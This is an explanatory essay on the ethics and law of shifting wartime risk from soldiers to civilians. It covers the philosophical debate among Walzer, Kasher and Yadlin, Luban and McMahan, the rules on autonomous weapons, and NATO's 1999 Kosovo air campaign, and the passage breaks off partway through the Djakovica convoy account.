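# How much risk autonomous systems should absorb to protect civilians

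## What does it mean to shift the risks of war onto civilians?

In the study of war, risk transfer means choosing a way of fighting that lowers the danger to one's own forces and raises the danger to civilians. It often follows from force protection, the measures an army takes to keep its own troops and equipment from harm. Many of these measures, such as body armour and field hospitals, make soldiers safer without endangering civilians. Philosophers, lawyers and officers have argued for decades about decisions that make soldiers safer but civilians less safe, mostly assuming that the attacker is risking soldiers' lives. Armies now use uncrewed machines for some of the work, so the attacker may be risking only equipment.

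### How ordinary military choices move danger

Altitude is the plainest example of how risk shifts onto civilians. An aircraft that flies low is within reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Flying high puts it mostly out of reach, but its crew sees the ground less well and is less likely to notice that a column of trucks is carrying refugees. Similarly, a gun crew firing from many kilometres away is safe from rifles in the target building but cannot see who else is inside. Martin Shaw (2004), in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, wrote that bombing from high up and far away keeps soldiers safe but "inevitably leads to errors of targeting". That is a little too strong today, since a drone can film a street from a great height for hours and a guided bomb usually lands where its crew aims it. But an accurate bomb can still kill civilians if the crew is wrong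 about who is in the building.

Using a large bomb can also shift risk from troops to civilians. It makes it more likely that nobody in the target survives to shoot back, and it spares troops from having to go in and check, but it also kills the neighbours. In *Gaza and the Conduct of Urban War* (2026), Andy Milburn, a retired US Marine colonel who approved hundreds of strikes during the campaign to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul, criticised the Israeli military for routinely using 1,000- and 2,000-pound munitions in dense city blocks. He also criticised it for destroying whole residential towers to kill a militant in one apartment. He was answering John Spencer, a scholar of urban warfare, who holds that Israel has taken unprecedented care and that outsiders cannot tell whether a smaller munition would have been enough. Milburn replied that commanders always work from assumptions, and that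 one can ask whether theirs rested on current intelligence.

The length of time forces watch a target therefore affects the risk to civilians. A building that looks empty on a drone's video feed in the morning may shelter families by noon, so even a precise estimate of civilian harm can be out of date. According to Milburn, American forces came to insist on an "unblinking eye", meaning continuous observation of a target from its nomination until the strike, and he delayed strikes at any sign that civilians might be present. During a delay, the target may leave, and friendly troops nearby stay under fire. Milburn says that he had to balance restraint against protecting the Iraqi forces who were doing the fighting on the ground.

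Risk also shifts with the identification threshold, which is how sure a soldier or machine must be that a person is a lawful target before firing. If a man walks towards a patrol, each second the soldiers wait shows them more about him, such as whether he is carrying anything or stops when they shout, but it also brings him closer if he is an attacker. A low threshold saves soldiers from real attackers but kills more people who were only walking. An Israeli soldier who fought in Gaza in 2014 described a very low threshold to Breaking the Silence, an organisation that collects soldiers' testimony. The army had warned residents to leave certain neighbourhoods, and troops there understood that anyone they saw within about 200 metres "is dead on the spot", because "he isn't supposed to be there", the political scientist Yagil Levy reported in Good Authority. In effect, the order had troops decide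 whether to fire based on where a person was instead of what they could tell about him.

### Shaw's "risk-transfer war"

Shaw used the term "risk-transfer war" for the way the United States and its allies fought from the 1991 Gulf War onwards, and identified five elements in it. Most of the killing falls on the enemy's armed forces, which Shaw considers a real change from the mass bombing of cities in the Second World War. Local allies do as much of the ground fighting as possible. Civilians die in repeated small massacres that planners do not intend but can predict. Governments manage the news so that they do not lose public support over these deaths. They also tolerate indirect deaths from hunger, disease or wrecked water supplies more readily than direct ones, because blame for them is harder to assign.

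Shaw gathered estimates of the dead in four wars. He warned that all but the Western figures are highly questionable and indicate only orders of magnitude.

| War | Western troops killed by the enemy | Enemy troops killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Indirect civilian deaths from Western action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
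| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | few? |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | thousands or tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 (to January 2002) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 | thousands |

He was most troubled by a comparison from the first three months of the war in Afghanistan, when the enemy killed one American, a CIA officer, while American bombs killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians on a conservative estimate. He concluded that Western forces reduced the danger to civilians only enough to avoid bad publicity, which fell well short of the philosopher Michael Walzer's demand that soldiers accept some risk themselves.

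The table is good evidence of who died, but weaker evidence of why. A much stronger army will lose few soldiers almost whatever it does, so a lopsided count does not by itself prove that anyone shifted risk from soldiers to civilians. Proving that requires a comparison with another way of fighting the same battle.

### Levy's two kinds of risk transfer

Levy, in *Whose Life Is Worth More?* (2019), asks whether the military could have harmed fewer civilians by taking more of the risk itself. He grants that risk is "always partly shifted" and that nobody expects soldiers to take unlimited risks for civilians, so he wants to measure how much risk is shifted. He criticizes Shaw for treating the aversion to losing soldiers as fixed, and so being unable to explain why the same army shifts more risk in one month than in another.

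Levy's account starts from a "death hierarchy", the order in which a state ranks the lives of its soldiers, its own civilians and the enemy's civilians. Public support for using force and public willingness to see soldiers die both shape this ranking. When the public accepts the use of force but not soldiers' deaths, leaders tend to shift the risk to enemy civilians. When it accepts neither, leaders may stay out of the fight, even if that leaves their own civilians in danger.

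Levy describes two forms of risk transfer to enemy civilians. It is strategic when leaders rely so heavily on weapons fired from a distance that they need no ground troops. His main case is NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, and he also cites the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Later writers have taken this idea further, and E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* describes remote warfare in general as moving death and suffering onto local populations. Risk transfer is tactical when leaders send troops in but protect them with artillery, aircraft or loose rules about when to fire.

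The tactical form is harder to see because it can develop during a battle that began with good intentions. Coalition forces first attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah in April 2004 and stopped after three weeks, largely because of criticism over civilian deaths. For the second attack, in November, commanders planned a slower operation with strict rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a force may use its weapons. More civilians died than in the first attack, and the city suffered heavy destruction. According to Levy, the rules loosened as the fighting went on, so the original written orders don't show how the battle was actually fought.

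Death counts can also mislead, as Levy's comparison of two Israeli ground operations in Gaza shows. Writing in Good Authority, he used only the Israeli military's figures, which are lower than the UN's. The 2008–09 operation killed 295 civilians, and 9 soldiers died in the ground fighting, or about 33 civilians per soldier. In 2014 the figures were 761 and 44, or about 17 civilians per soldier. By that ratio, Israel had become more willing to risk its troops. But it killed 0.4 civilians for each Palestinian combatant in the first operation and 0.8 in the second, and Levy concluded that it had shifted more risk onto civilians in 2014. He argued that more soldiers died because the mission had changed to destroying tunnels in crowded districts defended by Hamas. That is plausible, but the change of mission could also explain some of the extra civilian deaths.

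Levy again compared dead soldiers with dead civilians when he wrote about the war that began in October 2023. The BESA Center's *Levy's Anti-IDF Argument Shows a Loss of Moral Direction* replied that his own figures pointed to an unusually high level of distinction between fighters and civilians. Those figures, as of October 2024, were Hamas's count of about 43,000 Gazans killed, Israel's count of about 17,000 fighters among them, and about 350 Israeli military casualties. If the rest of the Gazans killed were all civilians, that is roughly 74 civilians for each Israeli soldier and 1.5 for each fighter. Neither ratio is enough to apply Levy's own test, which depends on what a different way of fighting would have done.

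### The three legal rules

International humanitarian law, the body of law on conduct in war, has three rules that bear on shifting risk onto civilians. Their fullest wording is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined it.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilians lose this protection only while they are directly taking part in the fighting. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

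Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The treaty gives no number for "excessive".

The third rule requires attackers to take feasible precautions. They must do what is practicable to check what they are attacking, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm.

An attack can pass the first two rules and fail the third. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside. The target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that picks its own targets would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes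 mistakes a broom for a rifle. Both attacks are proportionate, but the article argues that bombing would be illegal because the drone does the same job with less harm. The case is fairly easy because the attacker loses no soldiers either way. None of the three rules specifies how much danger an attacker's own troops must accept, and lawyers disagree about how much that danger counts in deciding what is feasible.

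### Remote control and autonomy

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard. If it is remotely piloted, a person elsewhere watches its video feed, steers, and decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons include guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles.

Governments have been trying to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons in a UN expert group in Geneva. The group's *Rolling text* of December 2025 defines one as a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Shortly before, in a session for which the UN has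 a machine transcript, the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. So a weapon that can find its own targets within a class, such as tanks, counts as autonomous. At the same session, Turkey stated its view that the text leaves room for autonomous functions for "self-protection", within limits that a human has authorised. None of this is binding yet. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

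Remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons both take the attacker's soldiers out of immediate danger, but they differ in when someone decides how much risk the machine should take. A remote pilot can decide on the spot to fly lower for a clearer look and risk losing the aircraft. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to make that decision beforehand, in the design or in the orders.

### One building, three attacks

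In an imaginary case, fighters hold a building with civilians inside, and a commander can attack it in three ways.

| Attack | Expected civilian deaths | Expected soldier deaths | Chance of losing the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 4 | 0 | no robot used |
| Ground assault | 1 | 0.5 | no robot used |
| Robot assault | 1 | 0 | 60% |

"Expected" here means the average over many such attacks. An expected loss of half a soldier could be a 50% chance of losing one soldier or a 10% chance of losing five.

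Sending soldiers instead of bombing saves 4 − 1 = 3 civilians and loses 0.5 soldiers, or 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 civilians saved for each soldier lost. A commander who counts every life equally orders the assault, because it causes 1.5 deaths rather than 4. If a commander orders the bombing for no reason beyond these numbers, he or she is treating a soldier's life as worth at least six civilians' lives.

The robot saves the same 3 civilians without the loss of any soldiers. The expected loss is 0.6 of a robot, or one robot for every 5 civilians saved. The commander therefore has to decide what a robot is worth, rather than how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

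In practice, the probabilities are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the bomb would kill 2 civilians instead of 4, the ground assault saves only 1, and the rate falls from 6 civilians per soldier to 2. The rate also falls to 2 if the assault would lose 1.5 soldiers instead of 0.5. If both estimates are wrong, the assault loses more soldiers than it saves civilians. A commander with a few minutes of blurred video could easily make errors this large.

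Assaults also sometimes fail, leaving the fighters in the building, shooting at whoever is nearby. Suppose one robot assault in four fails and the commander then bombs the building. That adds up to one expected civilian death (a quarter of 4) and cancels as much as a third of the lives the robot was supposed to save. If the commander sends in soldiers instead, that adds back an eighth of an expected soldier death.

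## How much danger must soldiers accept to spare civilians?

In the imaginary building case, a commander who bombs instead of sending soldiers in saves half a soldier on average and kills three more civilians. The philosophers and lawyers who argue about such choices mostly agree that the fighters inside are lawful targets, that the civilians are not, and that the attacker must make some effort to spare them. They disagree about whether that effort includes accepting danger to soldiers, how much danger, and whether it matters whose civilians they are.

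### Double effect and double intention

Most of the argument starts from the doctrine of double effect, an idea from Catholic moral theology about actions that have both good and bad effects. In war, it excuses soldiers who kill nearby civilians when they hit a military target, as long as they don't intend those deaths and the harm is not out of proportion to the value of the target. This applies even if the soldiers knew for certain that the civilians would die.

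Walzer thought this was too easy to satisfy. A gunner could fire the same shells and stay blameless by thinking only about the ammunition dump and not the houses beside it. David Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, called that "an absurd and dishonest mental game". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer therefore asked for a double intention. Soldiers must aim at the target and also aim to reduce foreseeable harm to civilians, even if doing so burdens or endangers them. This second duty is called due care.

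Walzer's example was Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this also gave any Germans a chance to come out shooting. Walzer called what Richards did "fighting well", which is what people expect of soldiers, rather than heroism.

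In the book, Walzer put the limit of the duty roughly where more risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In 2009, he and the philosopher Avishai Margalit wrote that soldiers need not take suicidal risks or risks that make the mission impossibly difficult. This is close to the older tradition in military ethics. *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says that tradition obliges soldiers to accept extra risk at least up to the point where the mission fails. The essay criticizes the tradition for treating soldiers' survival as a concession to military necessity and not as an obligation in itself.

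### The soldier as a citizen in uniform

In 2005, two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin, proposed a code of ethics for fighting terrorism based on the state's obligation to its soldiers. As Ziv Bohrer and Mark Osiel describe it in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, the code puts first the safety of a state's own civilians and any others under its effective control, meaning that it has established authority over the area and can exercise it. The state's soldiers come next. Foreign civilians outside its control, such as a militant's neighbours in Gaza, come last.

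The argument for putting soldiers ahead of a militant's neighbours starts from a democratic state's highest duty, which is to protect its citizens' lives. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. On this view, defending other citizens is a compelling reason but sparing the neighbours is not, because the militant chose to operate among them and the state does not control the place. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) put this as a question that any soldier may ask his commanders: what justifies the risk? They thought it weak to answer that the neighbours are not attacking anyone uninvolved in the fighting, since the soldier isn't either.

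Their code still requires soldiers to warn civilians where this would not wreck the mission, and to try to reduce civilian harm even when the expected harm is already proportionate. But Bohrer and Osiel point out that the two men make no exception for cases where the extra danger to soldiers would be slight.

In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, Jeff McMahan (2010) argued that a state's duty to protect its soldiers does not by itself permit those soldiers to harm other people. He imagined his mother sending him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, telling him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. Her instruction gives him no more permission to hurt them than an orphan would have. He also noted that if soldiers could put their own lives first only because their state had a duty to protect them, Palestinian fighters,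 who have no such state, could never do so, however just their cause.

One could read Kasher and Yadlin more modestly, as saying only that a state cannot demand that a citizen die for a foreigner. McMahan replied that if a burden is too great for a state to force on its own citizens, it is also too great to force on another state's citizens. A state with no other way to win may have to accept defeat. This seems to be the doctrine's weakest point, and the 2016 restatement does not fix it. The restatement explains at length why the state owes the soldier a reason, but says much less about why the neighbour should bear the harm when the state has no such reason.

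### Four versions of a kibbutz

Margalit and Walzer made their case in 2009 with an imagined scenario in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz on the Lebanese border, and the Israeli army has to take it back. They gave four versions, in which the civilians inside are, in turn, Israelis, foreign volunteers who support Israel, foreigners who came to protest against Israeli policy, and villagers whom Hezbollah has brought over from Lebanon to use as shields.

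The versions differ only in the civilians' citizenship and opinions. Margalit and Walzer thought that neither should affect how carefully soldiers fight, so the army must take the same risks to avoid killing the Lebanese as it would to avoid killing the Israelis. Their general test is to fight among foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that the kibbutz is in Israel and so under Israel's effective control. Retaking it, they argued, would be police work, which allows no collateral damage, and applying that standard abroad would forbid nearly every attack and encourage terrorists. Margalit and Walzer replied, rightly it seems, that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. Their test also does not forbid all civilian deaths, because it allows the same level of harm Israel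 would accept if its own captured citizens were inside.

The two sides also argued about what "accepting costs" means. Kasher and Yadlin said they already followed Walzer on this, since a cost need not involve danger. In the 2008–09 Gaza operation, the army had dropped leaflets, made more than 150,000 warning calls and fired non-lethal warning shots. Margalit and Walzer recalled that American forces in Vietnam had also warned civilians to leave certain zones, but some always stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare these people has to find out whether they are still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

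Margalit and Walzer allowed some favouritism. Israel could send commandos to rescue its citizens from Entebbe airport in Uganda without promising to do the same for other countries' citizens. But rescuing people is different from attacking near them, because attacking soldiers create the danger.

In *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, the law professor Robert Sloane raised an objection that is hard to answer against the test of treating enemy civilians like one's own. North Korea's government would readily sacrifice its own people, so it could pass the test while killing enormous numbers of foreigners. The test can be used to identify an army that cares less about foreigners, but not to determine how much care is enough. Sloane also objected that no army has ever treated enemy civilians like its own. That is a good reason not to read the test as existing law, but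 it doesn't rule the test out as a moral rule, since armies often break those too.

His remaining objection was that states, like parents, may favour those close to them. Luban answered that soldiers may take heroic risks for their own people that they would not take for strangers, but the minimum they owe is the same for everyone. He compared the opposite view to thinking that one may drive less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners.

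### "Some risk" or none

When the two sides returned to the subject in 2016, Walzer held that soldiers must accept "some risk". Kasher and Yadlin thought this useless as an order, because thousands of soldiers cannot act together if each commander decides differently how much "some" is. They denied wanting zero risk, since ground combat is always dangerous, and proposed separating "justified" from "excessive" risk. They considered it excessive to send soldiers to separate terrorists from their remaining neighbours after civilians have been thoroughly warned and most have left.

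They gave the example of a terrorist in a building with civilians. The army could bomb it, send infantry in to bring the civilians out first, or use an armoured tractor to start collapsing the walls until the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. They chose the tractor and thought it would be wrong to send the infantry. Most people would choose the tractor if it worked, so the example does little to show what the army should do when it can only bomb or send infantry.

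A footnote gives a closer case, in which militants in Gaza are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot, where it could kill about 20 people. Fighting them on the ground could kill 10 soldiers, and bombing them would endanger a few of the militants' neighbours. But the infantry would probably arrive too late to stop the launch, which is a reason to bomb regardless of how much a soldier's life is worth compared with a neighbour's.

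Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, described Kasher and Yadlin's "official" position as zero additional risk, meaning none beyond what the mission requires. He doubted that they could hold to it, because they also accept proportionality. Sometimes the attack that is safest for soldiers would kill too many civilians to be proportionate, so the soldiers would have to attack in a more dangerous way and accept "some risk" after all. He thought a democracy could answer the soldier's question by saying that it was trying not to kill innocent people.

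Kasher and Yadlin can answer the argument about proportionality. If bombing is unlawful, the army can call off the attack, or it can say that a ground assault is now the only way to do the job, so its risks are part of the mission. The disagreement is therefore over attacks that are already proportionate, when another way of attacking would be more dangerous for soldiers but kill fewer civilians. Walzer thinks soldiers should sometimes accept the greater danger, while Kasher and Yadlin would not ask them to.

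### Counting every life equally

Luban agreed with Walzer's conclusion but wanted a way to compare the two risks. He defined a risk transfer ratio for choosing between fighting at close quarters and fighting from a distance:

risk transfer ratio = extra risk to civilians from fighting at a distance ÷ extra risk to soldiers from fighting close up

If every life has equal worth, soldiers may not choose the distant attack when the ratio is above one, because they would be exposing civilians to a larger risk to avoid a smaller one themselves. On the simplest version of this rule, they need not choose the close attack when the ratio is below one. Luban thought that soldiers should accept more risk than this as a matter of professional honour. Like firefighters, they accept danger as part of the job, and their own weapons create the danger to civilians. A person whose blasting work goes wrong should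 not run away and leave bystanders to face the explosion, even if the accident was not her fault.

Luban tried the ratio on Richards's cellars with invented numbers. Suppose a grenade thrown without warning is certain to kill or injure any civilians below, and a warning gives any Germans below a 50% chance of hurting Richards. Comparing those two risks gives a ratio of 2, but if only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, Richards's risk per warning falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% and the ratio rises to 20. (Counting the cellars with no civilians lowers it slightly, to 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18.) Luban added that the size of the risk matters too. A 5% chance of death or injury may be fair to ask of a soldier, while 50% is probably too much. Walzer told Luban that he had assumed the danger to Richards was minimal.

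Luban sometimes compares the risk to one soldier with the risk to one civilian, and sometimes compares total deaths. These can give opposite answers. Suppose 100 soldiers each accept an extra 1% risk of death to lower one civilian's risk by 50 percentage points. The civilian's risk falls 50 times as much as each soldier's rises, which favours accepting the danger. But on average the army loses one soldier for every half a civilian saved, which favours refusing it. The equal worth of soldiers' and civilians' lives does not by itself settle which comparison to use.

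His critics also dispute his assumption that soldiers are usually safer than civilians because they are armed, trained and armoured. Kasher and Yadlin list mines, roadside bombs and tunnels, and note that the enemy aims at soldiers, who do not usually aim at nearby civilians. Walzer replied that civilians have still fared far worse in the wars since Korea. Neither point settles the ratio, which depends on how much danger a change of tactics adds or removes. Checking one more room may add only a little danger for a soldier who is already in a great deal of it.

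Another objection is that an army needs its soldiers alive to win. Luban answered that this counts the soldier twice, once as a human being and once as a military asset. An asset is also something a commander may sacrifice, and nobody knows which of the dead civilians would have become a surgeon. Bohrer and Osiel disagreed. They imagined an enemy plot to assassinate an army's chief of staff, which the army can stop only by an attack that kills more than one civilian. They thought few people would forbid that attack, because the chief is so useful. They are probably right that usefulness sometimes counts, but a chief of staff is an unusual case, so the example does little to justify bombing a building to protect one rifle squad.

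Luban also refused to count a public's dislike of casualties as a military reason. If it counted, the army of a more faint-hearted country would be allowed to kill more foreign civilians.

### Who the war is for

McMahan reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He rejected Margalit and Walzer's claim that soldiers are fair targets because they can injure people, since somebody defending herself against a mugger can too. In his view, people become liable to attack through what they have done, above all by fighting for an unjust cause. Soldiers who fight justly are usually not liable to harm, though some civilians who share responsibility for an unjust war may be liable to some.

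Margalit and Walzer feared that if we consider our soldiers as innocent as the enemy's civilians, we will see no reason for soldiers to take risks to protect those civilians. McMahan granted that innocent civilians are not all in the same position. Suppose a government has imprisoned 100 civilians and will kill 50 of them at random. An intervening army can save them with an attack that kills five of the prisoners or with one that kills five civilians in a neutral country. He thought the army should choose the first attack, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, while the neutral civilians stand to gain nothing. For the same reason, soldiers may let the people they are rescuing bear some of the danger.

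Soldiers may not leave all of the danger to civilians, for two reasons. First, taking risks is their job. A passer-by does nothing wrong if he stops a beating in a way that keeps him safe but bruises the victim, but a police officer should accept a smaller injury to spare the victim a larger one. Second, killing an innocent person is worse than letting one die, even if the person you let die is yourself. Kasher and Yadlin had argued that a state that lets its citizens die, when it can and should protect them, has in effect decided to kill them. McMahan replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that protecting citizens matters more than not killing other people.

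Conscripts are a harder case for his view. He held that fairly drafted soldiers take on the duties of the job like any other soldier, but that those drafted unjustly do not, though he thought unjust drafting would be rare in just wars. He also allowed that an army may sometimes protect its soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk if it needs those soldiers to win a just war and so prevent more wrongful killing. But that reason applies as much to endangering its own civilians as to endangering foreign ones.

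An obvious problem is that soldiers on both sides usually believe their cause is just. McMahan agreed, so he wanted the law to protect all civilians strictly, whatever morality might allow in a particular war.

### Different rules for governments, commanders and soldiers

Bohrer and Osiel argued that these writers were all wrong to look for one rule for everybody from prime ministers to privates. A government deciding how to answer an attack can hardly predict how many civilians will die, and it owes something to its citizens in uniform, so Kasher and Yadlin's approach fits it best. A commander choosing between air strikes and house-to-house fighting has time to compare risks roughly in Luban's way. A soldier under fire has no time to calculate ratios and a strong urge to save himself and his friends. He needs a simple rule to counter that urge, and they thought Margalit and Walzer's would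 do.

Bohrer and Osiel's view of the soldier under fire is convincing, but their view of governments is less so, because the largest transfers of risk can come from leaders' decisions. Once leaders have decided to fight only from the air, no pilot or platoon can choose a ground assault. Bohrer and Osiel do say that the state's response must not go beyond the threat, but they would still give soldiers' safety the most weight in the decision that may matter most to civilians.

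### The building again

The disagreements are easier to see with numbers. In the building case, bombing kills four civilians on average and a ground assault kills one. Suppose 20 soldiers would make the assault, four civilian deaths would not be excessive, and nobody has an armoured tractor. The table varies how many soldiers would die in the assault.

| Expected soldier deaths (risk to each) | Soldiers rank above foreign civilians | Double intention | Every life counts equally |
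|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2.5%) | bomb | assault | assault (ratio 6) |
| 2 (10%) | bomb | assault, unless the mission would fail | assault (ratio 1.5) |
| 4 (20%) | bomb | unclear: is this close to suicidal? | either (ratio 0.75) |

If the civilians were the attackers' own, the answer would change to an assault under the first approach and stay the same under the other two. On Luban's stricter version, professional honour might require an assault even at a ratio of 0.75.

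McMahan would need to know more about the war. If the attackers' cause is unjust, they may not do either, because they have no just aim that could justify the civilians' deaths. If the cause is just and the people inside are hostages whom the attack will save, the soldiers have a somewhat better case for bombing than they would if those people were bystanders. Even then, it would be hard to justify killing three more hostages to save half a soldier on average.

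For Bohrer and Osiel, the answer would depend on who is deciding. A commander planning the attack the day before should compare the risks, while a squad already taking fire from the building should follow the simpler rule of doing what it can to spare the civilians.

The army could also do neither. Luban mentions that it could go around the building, and American soldiers back from Afghanistan told Walzer that there would be other chances to get the men on the roof. Kasher and Yadlin accept waiting if intelligence suggests there will be another chance, but they warn that sometimes it does not.

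### Which reasons depend on a person being in danger?

Some of these arguments apply only if the attacker is risking a human being. They include the soldier's right to life and Luban's claim that a soldier's life is worth as much as a civilian's. Kasher and Yadlin's central argument also depends on the soldier being a citizen to whom the state owes protection, and their point about conscripts depends on the soldier not having chosen to serve. The opposing argument that volunteers have agreed to take risks also applies only to people.

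Other reasons apply whether a soldier or a machine makes the attack. An army has a military interest in keeping whatever it needs to finish the mission and fight the next one. The civilians are innocent, the attacker's own weapons endanger them, and they may or may not benefit from the attack. The reasons for protecting the attacker depend much more on a person being there than the reasons for protecting civilians do, which is why the dispute looks different when an army risks a machine.

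### What the casualty figures from Gaza can show

Critics accused the Israeli army of following Kasher and Yadlin's code in Cast Lead, the 2008–09 Gaza operation. McMahan thought it reasonable to assume, given the two men's positions, that planners had at least considered the code, but this does not show that it changed what soldiers did.

The casualty ratios do not settle the question either. McMahan estimated that Israeli forces had probably killed more than 100 Palestinian civilians for each soldier they lost to Palestinian fighters. Levy's ratio for the same operation is much lower because he used the Israeli military's count of civilian deaths and included soldiers killed by friendly fire.

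Kasher, in *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War*, argued that counting Israeli dead understates the threat Israel faced. For example, one rocket hit a classroom in Ashkelon on a Saturday, when the room was empty. This is a fair point about whether Israel had reason to fight, but it doesn't settle whether soldiers could have fought in a way that killed fewer civilians. Walzer also had doubts about the figures. *Proportionality in Warfare*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him on the anger over a ratio of 100 Gazan deaths to each Israeli one. He thought the ratio would mean something quite different if all the dead had been fighters.

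The overall death tolls from the war that began in October 2023 cannot show how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept in a single strike. Milburn's criticism of the strikes on residential towers comes closer to showing this, because it concerns particular choices.

Even a reliable figure for the civilian deaths that officers accepted per strike would not by itself show whether an army was putting its soldiers ahead of civilians. If no ground assault was possible, a high figure would reflect how much the officers thought the target was worth, which is a question of proportionality. Kasher and Yadlin's code also forbids disproportionate attacks, so such a strike could break their rules as well as Walzer's. To tell whether the army was favoring its soldiers, one would need to know how many civilians would have been spared, and how many soldiers would have died, in the attacks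 it turned down.

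## Did NATO protect its pilots at civilians' expense in Kosovo?

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, after more than a year of fighting and expulsions there. The bombing ended in June, after 78 days, when President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces. NATO aircraft flew about 38,400 sorties (individual flights), including more than 10,000 strikes. Yugoslav forces shot down two aircraft, but rescuers recovered both pilots, and nobody on NATO's side died in combat. The bombing killed between 488 and 527 civilians in 90 incidents, according to Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign*.

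Critics say NATO kept its own people safe at civilians' expense. Some mean that pilots flew too high to see what they were bombing. Others mean that NATO left the Kosovo Albanians unprotected from Yugoslav forces by refusing to send in ground troops. These claims concern different decisions and mostly different victims.

### The 15,000-foot floor

Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, at first ordered pilots to stay above 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres). *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), lists the weapons that could hit aircraft only below that height. Shoulder-fired missiles were effective up to about 6,000 feet, the larger anti-aircraft guns to about 10,000, and heat-seeking missiles on vehicles to about 11,500. These weapons were small, numerous and easy to hide, and many gave off no radar signal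 that NATO could trace. Bigger radar-guided missiles could reach well above 15,000 feet, but their crews rarely hit anything because they mostly kept their radars off for fear of attracting a NATO missile.

Height matters little when the target is a building at a known location, and B-2 bombers dropped guided bombs from 40,000 feet with good accuracy. Height matters much more when a pilot has to decide what a moving vehicle is. NATO's rules of engagement required pilots to identify a target positively before bombing it.

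Short relaxed the 15,000-foot floor after pilots hit a refugee convoy in April. He told Air Force Magazine (*Short's View of the Air Campaign*, 1999) that pilots could now drop down briefly, check through binoculars whether they were looking at "tanks or tractors or buses", and climb back to safety. He also let them release weapons from below the floor.

### No invasion, and no Apaches

On the first day of the bombing, President Bill Clinton said he did not intend to send American troops into Kosovo to fight. His national security adviser, Samuel Berger, later argued that NATO would have lost the war without that statement, because the alliance would not have held together. Administration officials also expected Americans to react badly to casualties, but they may have misjudged the public. *Casualty Aversion* (Townsend 2000), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, cited several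 opinion studies which found that Americans would accept more combat deaths than their leaders assumed, provided the mission looked likely to succeed and both parties backed it.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted more pressure on the Yugoslav units in Kosovo, so he persuaded Washington to send Apache attack helicopters to Albania over the objections of the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps. Two Apaches crashed in training, and the second crash killed both crew members. None of the Apaches fought in Kosovo. According to Nardulli and colleagues, officials judged that the helicopters would face hundreds of guns and shoulder-fired missiles to attack a few scattered vehicles at a time.

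The Apache plan also shows that flying lower is not always safer for civilians. To get the helicopters through, the Army expected to fire rockets at places along the route where gunners might be hiding, without being able to see who else was there. The rules of engagement did not allow this. Loosening them would have protected the crews by endangering any civilians near the route.

### The convoy near Djakovica

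The fullest account of the convoy attack comes from a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY, in June 2000. On 14 April, NATO pilots over western Kosovo saw a trail of burning villages and concluded that Yugoslav forces were moving south and setting fire to houses. At about 10:30, an F-16 pilot spotted three dark green vehicles of the same shape near the house that had most recently caught fire. He took them for troop carriers and bombed the first one at about 11:10. (The times are probably GMT, since Human Rights Watch puts the start of the attack at 1:30 in the afternoon.)

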